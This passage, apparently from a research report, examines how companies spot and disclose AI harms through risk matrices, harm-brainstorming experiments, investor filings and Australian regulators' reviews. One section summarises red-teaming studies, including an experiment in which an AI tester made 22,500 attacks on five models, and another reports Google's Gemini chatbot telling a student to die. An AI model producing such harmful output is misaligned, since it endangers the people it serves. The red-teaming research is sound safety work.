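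Cox analysed such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks his example about fuel leaks and calls the error risk inversion. The errors occur because the bands are wide. If the two likelihood bands run from 20% to 40% and from 40% to 60%, the lower cell holds expected losses from £0.2m to £4m and the higher one from £0.4m to £6m. When a risk in each cell has an expected loss between £0.4m and £4m, the one in the lower cell could be the larger. Most pairs of nearby cells overlap in this way, and Cox concluded that matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

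Cox also worked out when a matrix's ratings will match the underlying numbers, a result that Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. At a minimum, every risk in the top category should have a larger expected loss than every risk in the bottom one. Many companies colour the cell for rare catastrophes red, which breaks this rule if the lowest likelihood band starts at zero. That cell then includes a one-in-a-million chance of losing £50m, an expected loss of £50, while a green cell might include a 15% chance of losing £500,000, an expected loss of £75,000.

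A company may have good reason to keep the red cell anyway, because a £50m loss could bankrupt it and expected loss does not reflect this. The same applies to the failure of an AI model that a whole sector relies on. But a matrix with such a cell mixes two ways of ranking risks, and readers cannot tell which one put a given risk near the top.

None of these faults favours legal or reputational harms in particular, since band edges can raise or lower any risk's rating. But a matrix can still underrate diffuse harm, depending on how staff count events. If they treat each £2 overcharge as a separate event, they would score the billing error 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood, giving a score of 5. If they treat the whole £800,000 as one event, they might score it 3 for impact and reach 15. Whose loss they count matters even more, as with the misstated refund rules, and redrawing the bands would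 not change that.

The wording of a form can change the numbers as well. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and Don MacGregor in which four groups estimated how deadly various illnesses are. One group was asked how many of every 100,000 people with diabetes die, and gave a typical answer of 487. Another was asked how many survive for each person who dies, and its answers worked out at 52 deaths per 100,000. A third estimated the number of survivors, which worked out at 5,666 deaths per 100,000. The statistical figure was 800. People filling in a risk register could give a very different score if asked "how likely is a complaint?" than if asked how many customers will lose money and never complain.

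The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts Cox's criticisms but defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and show many risks at a glance. However, Cox observed in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices lead to better decisions.

### Looking for AI harms with an aid

Experiments on AI harms are closer to filling in a risk register. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) studied 42 people at a large technology company who built applications by writing prompts for language models. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of a tool that summarises emails. They then practised on a toxic-text classifier with one of three aids, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser without help.

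Fourteen people used Farsight, which shows news reports of related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, the people affected and possible harms. Fourteen others used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and the rest used an existing written guide that includes a taxonomy of harms. In the final task, people who had used Farsight listed on average 2.42 more harms than at the start, those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

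The taxonomy therefore did not help people to list more harms, but it may have changed how they looked for them. Several called it a "mental checklist", and some thought more about under-represented groups. After using any of the three aids, more people began with who would use the product, whereas most had previously begun with how the software might fail. Farsight had the largest effect on whether they considered people who never use the product and harms that follow from other harms. Only one participant described the shift that critics of corporate categories would hope for, from "protecting the AI company" to considering end users.

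Farsight suggested that students without access to a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants thought such effects important, while others argued that a harm to somebody who does not use the product should not count. So even when a prompt suggests a diffuse harm, staff may leave it out because it does not fit their idea of a harm.

The longer lists were not clearly better. Wang and colleagues had seven raters judge how likely and how severe the harms were, and found no significant change. Four of the raters had co-written the paper, and the raters' agreement was only slight, so the ratings could have missed a real difference in either direction.

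Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, compared two starting lists of risks for the same product, a companion chatbot. Forty-five AI practitioners had written one in workshops, beginning with a blank page. For the other, the researchers had a language model play many people with an interest in the chatbot, from developers to regulators, and suggest others the first set had missed. They linked these simulated people in a network and favoured the risks raised by those who connected otherwise separate groups.

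Forty young chatbot users from non-Western countries, in 11 teams, then read one of the two lists and added consequences, followed by the consequences of those. Teams that started from the simulated list found substantially more risks overall than those that started from the practitioners' list. They also found more risks in how people interact with chatbots, and more systemic risks. In the paper, "systemic" covers indirect effects on society as well as failure across many firms, so much of what it describes is closer to diffuse harm.

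This is the best evidence that people who use a list made by insiders can pick up the insiders' blind spots. But both groups had a list, so the experiment does not show whether the practitioners' list was worse than having no list. Some of the extra risks may also have come directly from the simulated list rather than the teams' own thinking.

### Instructions for red teams

Red-teamers, who try to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, face the same choice between a list and open-ended instructions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the practice, says that vague instructions avoid steering testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, but leave the exercise without much structure. *STAR* (2024) warns that testers with open-ended instructions may cluster around weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, especially if the rewards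 go to harms that are easy to identify. When the NeurIPS conference asked AI researchers to describe the possible negative effects of their own work, the statements similarly converged on topics such as privacy and bias, often without specifics, according to analyses cited by Wang and colleagues.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how the wording of instructions affects the number of successful attacks. They rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to name a risk broadly, fairly precisely or very precisely, then gave them to an AI system acting as the tester. Across 22,500 attacks on five models, the broad and very precise versions both produced more successful attacks than the fairly precise version. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and those with explicit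 definitions of harm with fewer.

In the last result, success means that an attack drew out a harmful answer of the kind requested. It does not measure how many kinds of harm the testers found, so it does not show that definitions narrow a search. Feffer and colleagues conclude more generally that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that instructions and team make-up can influence which risks a red team covers, and adds that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

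### From short exercises to companies

The experiments on AI harms lasted minutes or hours, while a risk register stays in use for years. Participants in the Farsight study did the final task immediately after using the aid, so it is unknown whether the gain would have lasted a month. The effect of a bad list could also weaken over time, because colleagues, customers and auditors have many chances to point out what is missing. Feffer and colleagues used no human testers. In the other experiments, everyone except Zhou and colleagues' teams worked alone, whereas several people handle a register before it reaches a board.

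The AI experiments did not use the headings of a corporate register either. They show that a starting list and the wording of a task affect what people find, but they did not test whether headings such as "legal" and "reputational" make people miss diffuse harm in particular. The researchers also told people to look for harm, which may be the largest difference from ordinary work. When Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people before building Farsight, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts.

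Participants also had little to lose by being thorough, since they could list a harm without having to fix it, justify the cost of fixing it or explain to a manager why nobody had found it before the product went on sale.

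## What companies report about AI risk to investors

Participants in the experiments could list any harm without facing consequences, but publicly traded companies must give investors a list of their risks and can face penalties or lawsuits if it is misleading. Researchers have searched tens of thousands of these lists to find out which AI risks companies name.

### Which risks a company must report

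US public companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets. A company describes its business in Item 1 and the most significant risks to the company or its securities in Item 1A, "Risk Factors".

A company must report a risk to investors if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). The billing error described earlier costs customers £800,000 but the company only £16,000, and hardly any investor would sell shares over that. Even if a newspaper reported the error and the company's cost rose to £1.2 million, a company with billions in revenue could reasonably leave it out. A much smaller company might have to report it.

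The British equivalent of the risk section is part of the strategic report, which the Companies Act 2006 requires. Directors must describe the company's principal risks and uncertainties, and auditors must confirm that the strategic report is consistent with the accounts. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting regulator, advises companies to describe risks specific to them, but they don't have to follow this guidance, as Jaworski and Sutton (2026) point out in *The AI Risk Observatory*. In both countries, a harm to customers belongs in the report only if it is also a significant risk to the company.

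This approach is called financial materiality. Its supporters argue that companies don't need to report anything more, because harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Supporters of impact materiality want companies to report how they affect other people, even if it never costs the company anything. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards require both, which is called double materiality, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

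The SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI, as the law firm newsletter The Pomerantz Monitor notes (*The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting*, 2026). US law also doesn't broadly require AI developers to tell the public about dangerous behaviour by their models that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). The risk section is therefore one of the few places where many companies have to write publicly about AI risk.

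### What American companies wrote

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, and most of the increase came after 2022. The share that mentioned AI in their business description only doubled, from 12% to nearly 25%.

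About 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some may fear what rivals or criminals will do with AI. Others may have added a paragraph about AI because similar companies had one.

To find out what the risk sections contained, the researchers labelled 444 sentences by hand from 50 companies' filings for 2024. The labels were legal, competitive, reputational and societal, and a sentence could have more than one. The societal label covered everything outside the three business categories. The table gives the reported average number of sentences per filing for each label.

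| Companies | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 largest US technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 that first mentioned AI risk in 2024 and did not describe AI as part of their business | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Overall | 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The overall figures match a simple average of the three groups, which gives the ten technology companies as much weight as 20 others. Weighting every company equally gives about 10, 7, 2 and 4, in the same order.

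A bigger problem is that the averages can't be simple counts of sentences. Fifty filings averaging ten legal sentences each would contain 500, but the researchers labelled only 444 sentences in total. They may have counted a sentence once for every sub-label it received. If so, the table overstates legal risk, which had five sub-labels, compared with reputational risk, which had none. Legal risk leads reputational risk by about six to one, so it would probably still come first after a correction, but by a smaller margin.

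Sentences about legal risk were mostly about uncertain regulation, compliance costs, liability and intellectual property. In sentences about competitive risk, technology companies wrote about the large investments they needed to make, and other companies wrote about falling behind or losing customers to new rivals that use AI.

Much of what the societal label covers is a danger to the company, although the label suggests harm to the public. The most common topic under this label was cyberattacks and similar threats, which 27 of the 50 companies mentioned. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, expected cyberattacks to become more frequent as attackers adopted tools such as AI. Only ten companies mentioned that an AI system might work less well for some groups of people than for others.

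None of the 50 companies in the sample mentioned environmental harm from AI, job displacement, dangerous AI capabilities or the pollution of public information by AI-generated content. These are mostly diffuse or systemic harms. But the sample is small, and a topic that 2% of companies mention would be missing from more than a third of samples this size.

The largest technology companies tended to attribute societal risks to others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data. Meta warned that it might have no insight into how third parties use its AI. The technology companies rarely acknowledged that their own development work might contribute to these risks, and they usually discussed problems such as bias in general or hypothetical terms. Companies outside the technology industry mentioned AI's technical limits more often. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment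 company, admitted that neither its sponsor nor the businesses it owns could fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs.

### What British companies wrote

Jaworski and Sutton examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. They extracted 24,189 passages that mentioned AI, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to classify them. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. Among the 339 reports they had collected for 2026, it was 66.4%.

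These years are publication years, so most reports from 2025 cover 2024. The British figure of 41.2% is therefore close to the American figure of 43% for the same period, although the two teams used different methods. Larger companies mentioned AI risk far more often. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, mentioned it, compared with 6.4% of reports from AIM, the exchange's junior market.

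The language model also sorted the risks into ten categories, and a passage could belong to several. The table gives the percentage of all reports that mentioned each category.

| Risk category | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic or competitive | 1.7 | 5.9 | 27.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.9 | 4.1 | 25.7 |
| Operational or technical | 1.6 | 5.9 | 24.2 |
| Regulatory or compliance | 1.5 | 5.1 | 20.5 |
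| Reputational or ethical | 1.3 | 3.4 | 15.9 |
| Third parties or supply chain | 0.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Information integrity | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Workforce | 0.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Environment | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| National security | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Almost no reports mentioned the categories closest to diffuse harm in 2020. Three reports mentioned workforce effects that year, compared with 132 in 2025. Mentions of information integrity, which includes deepfakes and misinformation, rose from one report to 162 over the same period. No report mentioned AI's environmental impact in 2020, and about 45 did in 2025.

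The shares for particular categories are uncertain. In a check against 474 passages labelled by a human annotator, the language model found 97% of those that described a risk, and 82% of the passages it marked as risks did describe one. But the average overlap between its risk categories and the annotator's was only 0.33 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose. For example, the overlap would be one in three if the annotator marked a passage "regulatory" and the model marked it "regulatory", "reputational" and "cybersecurity".

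Jaworski and Sutton inspected passages with low agreement and thought that many of the model's extra labels were valid. But no second person labelled the passages, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed. The top three categories are only about three percentage points apart, so their order could easily change with another annotator. The wide gap between competitive risk and environmental impact is more reliable.

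In 2025 about one in five of the British reports that mentioned AI risk touched on the workforce, while none of the 50 American companies mentioned job displacement. This may be because the British heading is broader and includes skills shortages and employees' difficulty in adopting AI. A company could report these as problems for itself without considering what happens to people who lose their jobs.

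### Many warnings, little detail

Because a company can mention a risk without having examined it, Jaworski and Sutton had the model grade each passage by how much a reader could learn from it. A generic statement that AI might affect the business counted as boilerplate. A warning that AI regulation might affect compliance counted as moderate, because it named an area of risk but no response. A substantive passage had to describe a specific risk and a concrete response, such as spending £5 million to make three AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a given date.

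Only 4.3% of all British reports in 2025 discussed AI risk substantively. Of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk, 67 (about 10%) were substantive, about 79% were moderate and 11% were boilerplate. The substantive share of these reports has stayed near 10% since 2023, while the number of reports mentioning AI risk has more than tripled, so most of the growth has been in warnings that give few details. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found standard wording in all three of their groups, although they did not measure it.

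British companies hardly ever reported AI harm that had already happened. The model found passages about such harm in seven of the 9,821 reports. Jaworski and Sutton read those passages and judged that four of the reports described real incidents caused by AI.

They offer several explanations for the vagueness. Annual reports may encourage cautious language about anything new, boards may lack the information to be specific, and companies may want to show regulators that they are aware of the subject. Companies may also fear that details would expose them to liability.

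Companies can also easily add another vague paragraph when the risk section is already long. US risk sections have kept growing although the SEC tried to shorten them in 2020, according to *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, a study by Deloitte and the University of Southern California published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Investors seem to gain little from the extra text. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that investors lack information about AI that they can use in decisions.

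The number of reports that mention a risk is therefore weak evidence that companies have looked for the harm. If a bank copies a sentence about biased algorithms from a competitor's filing, it will be counted as reporting that risk even if nobody at the bank has tested its lending model for bias.

### Why another count put reputation first

The Conference Board, a business research organisation, found a different order among companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that reputational risk was the most cited in 2025, by 38% of companies, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%. The share of companies reporting any AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*. The 2025 figures covered filings available by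 mid-August, and the organisation later put the share reporting AI risk for the year at 83%, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

Much of the difference comes from what counts as reputational. Under reputational risk, The Conference Board included 45 companies that worried about AI projects failing or disappointing, 42 that worried about mistakes by AI that deals with customers, and 24 that worried about privacy. Vien adds that the heading also covered false outputs, bias and competitive threats. Jaworski and Sutton would have put a failed AI system under operational risk and failure to keep up with AI under competitive risk, while Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would have counted bias and privacy as societal. The Conference Board's later report on Europe, *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), calls reputational risk an "umbrella category"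 in American filings.

Putting all three topics above under other headings could have cut the reputational share from 38% to about 16%, because they account for up to 111 of the roughly 190 companies in that share. The lower figure is close to the British one of 15.9%, though the match is probably a coincidence.

The Conference Board also seems to have put most companies under only one heading. Its totals for reputation and cybersecurity, plus the companies it lists under other headings, come to roughly 390 entries for 360 companies. In the British study, by contrast, reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 had between three and four categories on average. When most companies appear only once, those counted under a broad heading can be left out of narrower ones that also apply.

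Results also depend on whether researchers count companies or sentences. If a company writes one sentence about its reputation and 15 about regulation, counting companies gives the two topics equal weight, while counting sentences gives regulation 15 times as much. This helps to explain why reputation ranked so low in the American academic study, where even the technology companies averaged only two sentences about it.

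The risks a company reports also depend on what kind of company it is. S&P 500 companies are large and many have well-known brands to protect, while the British reports include investment funds and small companies that few consumers have heard of. The Conference Board found that large European companies most often described AI as a cybersecurity threat.

But researchers can reach different figures even for the same companies. The Autonomy Institute also studied the S&P 500's 2025 filings and found that two in five companies disclosed cyber threats from AI, twice the Conference Board's figure, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*.

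### Threats to the company still lead

Threats to the company rank first in all three counts, which supports part of the claim that corporate categories favour legal, reputational and competitive harms. Competitive risk is near the top in both academic studies. Legal risk ranks first in the American study but fourth in the British one, behind cybersecurity and operational failures. Reputational risk ranks last of the four labels in the American study and fifth of ten in the British one. It ranks first only where researchers define it very broadly.

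Reputation may still matter more than the academic counts suggest. According to the Conference Board, European companies often describe reputational damage as how a technical error or a biased result leads to lost customers and closer scrutiny. A company may mention biased outputs in its filing because it fears for its reputation, and a researcher could reasonably label that sentence as a bias risk or a reputational one.

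Deepfakes and workforce effects now appear in a noticeable minority of British reports. This growth in societal topics is evidence against a strict version of the claim, in which risk categories would keep such harms out. But companies can cover more of these topics without changing whose losses they count. A bank may mention deepfakes because criminals could use them to impersonate its customers, and an energy company may mention AI's electricity use because of the cost.

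### Disclosure and knowledge

Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge the main objection to this evidence, which is that filings record what companies tell investors, not necessarily what they know. A company with detailed disclosures is not necessarily better run than one that discloses nothing, and may simply face more scrutiny. Companies that report using AI also do not always report it as a risk. In the British data infrastructure sector, 55% of reports in 2025 described using AI but only 10% mentioned it as a risk, although the sector had just 20 reports.

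Filing rules require companies to report material risks to themselves, so those risks would dominate the lists even if staff paid close attention to risks to everyone else. Lawyers also shape the lists. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025), an article in the National Law Review, calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive", but argues that which risks companies choose to highlight is still revealing.

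Allmendinger and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by comparing filings with harms that had already become public. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to filings the companies made before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and people checked samples of the results. For half of the matched incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing.

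Companies missed half of the incidents, and the share they missed varied by type of incident. They had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or the concentration of power. They missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78% of those that harmed society.

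Alphabet, Google's parent company, has warned investors about some types of AI risk but not others. In November 2024 its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings already warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filing before the changes or in the one after.

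To check whether the gap merely reflected differences between companies, Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents at the same company, and the gap remained. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures but none of its harms to society. The researchers also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to estimate the disclosure rate if type made no difference. For harms to society, the expected rate was 29% and the actual rate was 1%.

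The share of all incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and companies now disclose the relevant risk for nearly all incidents of discrimination or offensive content that cause non-economic harm to groups of people. But for harms to society at large, the missed share was 99% before 2024 and 96% afterwards. British companies' growing references to misinformation and jobs may therefore be weak evidence of whether companies disclose the harm their own systems do to society.

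Companies must have known about many of these incidents, since the databases rely largely on press coverage. Yet when a company had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, it added that type afterwards in only 9% of cases. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 incidents at 21 listed companies through the next 12 months of filings and found that the companies disclosed the specific incident in only 1.3% of cases. So the objection is right that a company can know about a harm and leave it out of its filings.

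But the risks companies leave out follow a pattern, and how much each harm hurts the company itself would explain much of it. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy breach can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, while readers of a weakened press rarely have a claim against a search engine. The exceptions mostly fit this explanation too. Companies had not disclosed the relevant risk before 42% of fraud incidents, but many of these involved scam advertisements on platforms that US law largely shields from liability for what others post. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of 150 incidents, perhaps because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in a company that large.

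Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what each incident cost, so they can't tell whether a harm missing from a company's filings cost it nothing or cost it something it failed to report. Their result also depends on how finely they sort the risks. With seven broad types instead of 24, companies missed 42% of incidents. When any warning of harm from AI counted as a match, they missed 26%. The study leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

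Filings might also influence what companies notice. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies may begin to monitor a risk internally once they have disclosed it. If so, the test of whether a risk is material to investors would help determine which harms enter the risk register. The researchers did not study any company's internal practices to check this.

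## Surveys, interviews and regulators' reviews inside firms

A regulator can ask a company for internal policies and risk assessments that investors don't see. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees companies and financial services, sent notices to 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms to find out how they handled the risks of AI.

### What ASIC asked for

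ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 624 uses of AI, in operation or development at the firms in December 2023, that directly or indirectly affected consumers. Most relied on well-understood statistical techniques, for example to predict whether a borrower would default. Generative AI made up 5% of the uses in operation and 22% of those in development.

ASIC asked the firms which risks they had identified for each use of AI, how they reduced them and how they monitored the results. It also read their AI strategies, risk frameworks and policies, and met 12 of the firms in June 2024. For firms with many uses, it examined a selection in detail. The answers are closer to a risk register than an annual report is, because staff had to list the risks of particular systems.

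| What firms had in place | Number of firms (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Policies on risks that are relevant but not specific to AI, such as privacy, security and data quality | Nearly all |
| Risk policies or procedures updated for AI | About half |
| AI policies, guidance or checklists that mention fairness or related ideas, such as discrimination | 12 |
| Principles or rules on telling consumers about AI | 10 |
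| Specific arrangements for consumers to contest what an AI system produces | None |

Even these counts are generous, because some of the 12 firms mentioned fairness only as a principle, and ASIC could not tell how staff applied it. Some of the ten told staff only to consider whether to tell consumers. Several firms said customers could use the ordinary complaints process, but customers who do not know that AI was involved are unlikely to complain about it.

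### The business lens

ASIC found that some firms assessed risks "through the lens of the business rather than the consumer". ASIC did not count these firms, so the finding rests on examples.

Some firms used identity checks built on models from overseas. They listed the risk that a fraudster would get through, and had staff review customers who failed the check. They did not list the risk that the models would wrongly fail some groups of Australians more often than others, which could happen if the training data did not represent them. Other firms recognised that a model could give a wrong answer but noted that the customer could contest it or staff could override it. They did not consider that a customer might give up on an application, perhaps without ever learning that AI was involved.

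When monitoring models, firms often compared the results with business measures and did not look for harm to consumers. When results drifted, a firm might simply move the model's thresholds to fit its risk appetite again. One firm found that its model underestimated the risk of a group of customers and adjusted it, which raised their prices. The firm kept the new settings even after other assessments suggested that some of these customers might qualify for a lower price.

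These firms also missed legal risks. Australian law requires them to provide financial services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", so unfair treatment by a model could already put them in breach. A marketing model could also select customers for whom a product was unsuitable, which could break the rules on selling financial products. Firms generally did not identify this risk until ASIC raised it. These findings qualify the claim that corporate categories favour legal harms. The firms had policies for legal risks they had managed for years, such as privacy, but often overlooked how using AI could lead them to breach a long-standing duty.

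Few firms mentioned biased algorithms without prompting. When ASIC asked about bias directly, more firms showed that they had considered and reduced the risk. This resembles the fault-tree experiments, in which people gave too little weight to causes missing from their list. But here some staff evidently knew about the missing item and had not written it down, so adding a question to the form would have improved the record more than their knowledge. Other firms knew that biased data could affect results but did not appear to test regularly for differences between groups. ASIC's evidence does not show whether they were avoiding an unwelcome answer or had never assigned anyone to test.

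### A credit score that nobody could explain

One firm reported ten uses of AI. It had no overall AI strategy, had not set out the main AI risks in its risk framework and had given none of the uses a risk rating. One of the ten was a model that scored loan applicants on their chance of default, and a poor score could lead the firm to refuse credit or offer less.

About ten months after the firm began using the model, an internal report to a senior committee described it as a "black box". Staff could not explain which variables went into an applicant's score or how they affected it. The developers had "limited understanding" of the outside platform they had used, important documentation was missing, and the firm had no proper monitoring process. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. It still planned to expand its use of AI because it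 feared falling behind competitors.

The warning reached senior managers even though the firm had no risk category for it, which counts against a strict version of the claim. But it reached them as a problem of documentation and control. ASIC does not describe any attempt to find applicants the model had wrongly rejected, and a firm could fix everything on the committee's list without looking for them.

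ASIC cites a second lender as an example of better practice. The lender's weekly monitoring picked up unexpected scores from a similar model. Staff traced the cause, checked whether any consumers had lost out and found that none had.

### How far the review can be trusted

ASIC chose firms that it thought were likely to use AI, and says they are not representative of their industries. It did not test how any model affected consumers, so its review can show that a firm failed to check for bias but not that bias occurred. ASIC also thinks some firms had good reason to list few consumer harms, because many of their systems only assisted staff, who made the final decisions.

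Firms know that a regulator will judge their answers and have a reason to look careful, so any gaps that remain in those answers are probably real. But ASIC's job is to protect consumers and markets, and its questions reflected that. It left out back-office systems, trading, and models that firms use to comply with other regulators' laws. The review therefore provides little evidence about whether firms noticed harm to their own workers or the danger of many firms relying on the same model.

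Some firms needed extra time to list their uses of AI. While answering ASIC, one found that some models were missing from the register meant to cover them all. Whatever risk categories a company uses, it cannot assess the harm from a system that is missing from its records.

### What the regulators asked for next

ASIC followed its findings with questions for firms, such as how they would identify risks to consumers and who was accountable for results. By August 2025, ASIC (2025) listed better AI governance alongside cyber security among its aims. In January 2026, its then chair, Longo, named cyber-attacks and consumer harm from advanced technology as separate issues in *Key issues outlook 2026*, without ranking them.

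The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the safety of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large institutions in late 2025. In a letter of 30 April 2026, it put cyber threats first among its observations for executives (APRA, 2026). It also found that firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology", which misses features such as inherent bias and models whose behaviour changes. Few firms continuously monitored their models for problems such as bias. APRA proposed no additional requirements at that stage.

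ASIC's own letter followed on 8 May (ASIC, 2026). It asked firms to take 12 steps, including faster software updates, tighter control of access and rehearsals for attacks, and to discuss the letter at their boards and risk committees. The letter does not mention bias or fairness. Neither does *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (APRA and ASIC, 2026), which the two regulators published in August after nine meetings with more than 380 organisations. That paper covers security, decisions in a crisis, recovery and shared suppliers.

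The regulators' messages to boards therefore did shift towards cyber risk, and with reason. Attackers were using the newest models to find weaknesses that had previously taken teams of professionals months to find, according to the ASIC commissioner Simone Constant (ASIC, 2026). ASIC's corporate plan for 2026–27 still commits it to watching for harms or risks to consumers from banks' growing use of AI (ASIC, 2026), and in announcing the plan it also promised more attention to AI in banks' customer-facing services (ASIC, 2026). But a board that put the May letter on its agenda would have discussed hacking, and ASIC sent no similar letter about unfair treatment that year.

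The law firm Mallesons, in *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026), also describes two court cases in which firms admitted that cyber failings had breached duties such as the duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. In one of them, FIIG Securities had to pay A$2.5 million. Mallesons says only that unfair bias in AI could support a claim under the same duty, so a risk officer comparing the two would find a known cost only for cyber failings.

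The turn to cyber risk did draw directors' attention to one systemic risk that company risk registers tend to miss, the failure of a shared AI supplier. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on a single supplier for several uses of AI, and that few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. It told them to plan for "systemic failure scenarios". In August APRA and ASIC suggested that boards ask, "What happens if a common provider fails?" Treating systemic risk as a security matter covers outages and attacks better than it covers many lenders' models making the same bad decisions while working normally.

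### Which risks managers say they act on

For its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people from about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. All of them were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. Of them, 74% considered inaccuracy a "highly relevant" risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity, more than for any other risk.

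That order only partly supports the claim that firms look mainly at legal, reputational and competitive harms. A respondent who chooses "inaccuracy" may be worried about a customer who receives false advice or about an error in the company's own sales forecast, and the answer does not show which.

McKinsey's respondents were also more likely to call a risk relevant than to say that their organisation was working on it, in almost every category. The gap was especially wide for infringement of intellectual property and for personal privacy. Both can lead to lawsuits or fines, so even a recognised legal risk does not guarantee a budget. Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices.

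Whether a firm acts on a risk may depend more on having a department that already handles it than on how highly the firm ranks it. FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward* reports McKinsey's 2023 survey of 1,684 people, in which 56% saw inaccuracy as a risk of generative AI and 53% saw cybersecurity as one. But 32% were working to reduce inaccuracy, compared with 38% for cybersecurity. Many companies already had security teams that could take on the new problem, while few would have had a team for false answers. The 2023 figures are not a baseline for the 2026 ones because the respondents and wording were different.

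Companies' attention to fairness, jobs and the environment is harder to establish. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels between May and June 2026, asking which of 15 risks their organisations were working to mitigate. The list included fairness, workforce displacement, environmental impact and political stability, so respondents could report work on several diffuse harms. It also split cybersecurity into two risks, attacks that deceive people and attacks on technical weaknesses. The fault-tree research suggests that splitting a risk this way makes it seem more important.

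Tinkoff and colleagues compared "high performers", the organisations that profit most from AI, with the rest. The high performers worked on more risks, and were much more likely to act on technical attacks and on unauthorised actions by AI. This is some evidence against the idea that competition crowds out attention to risk. However, only 92 respondents belonged to this group, and a company that makes money from AI also has more money to spend on managing its risks.

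A company might not record job losses as a risk when it intends them. In the same survey, 39% of respondents whose organisations use AI expected it to reduce their workforce in the next year, and 14% said it had done so in the past year. About 80% said their organisations used AI to become more efficient. A manager who cuts jobs on purpose will probably enter the cuts in the budget as a saving, and may mention the people who lose their jobs in the risk register only if strikes or bad press seem likely.

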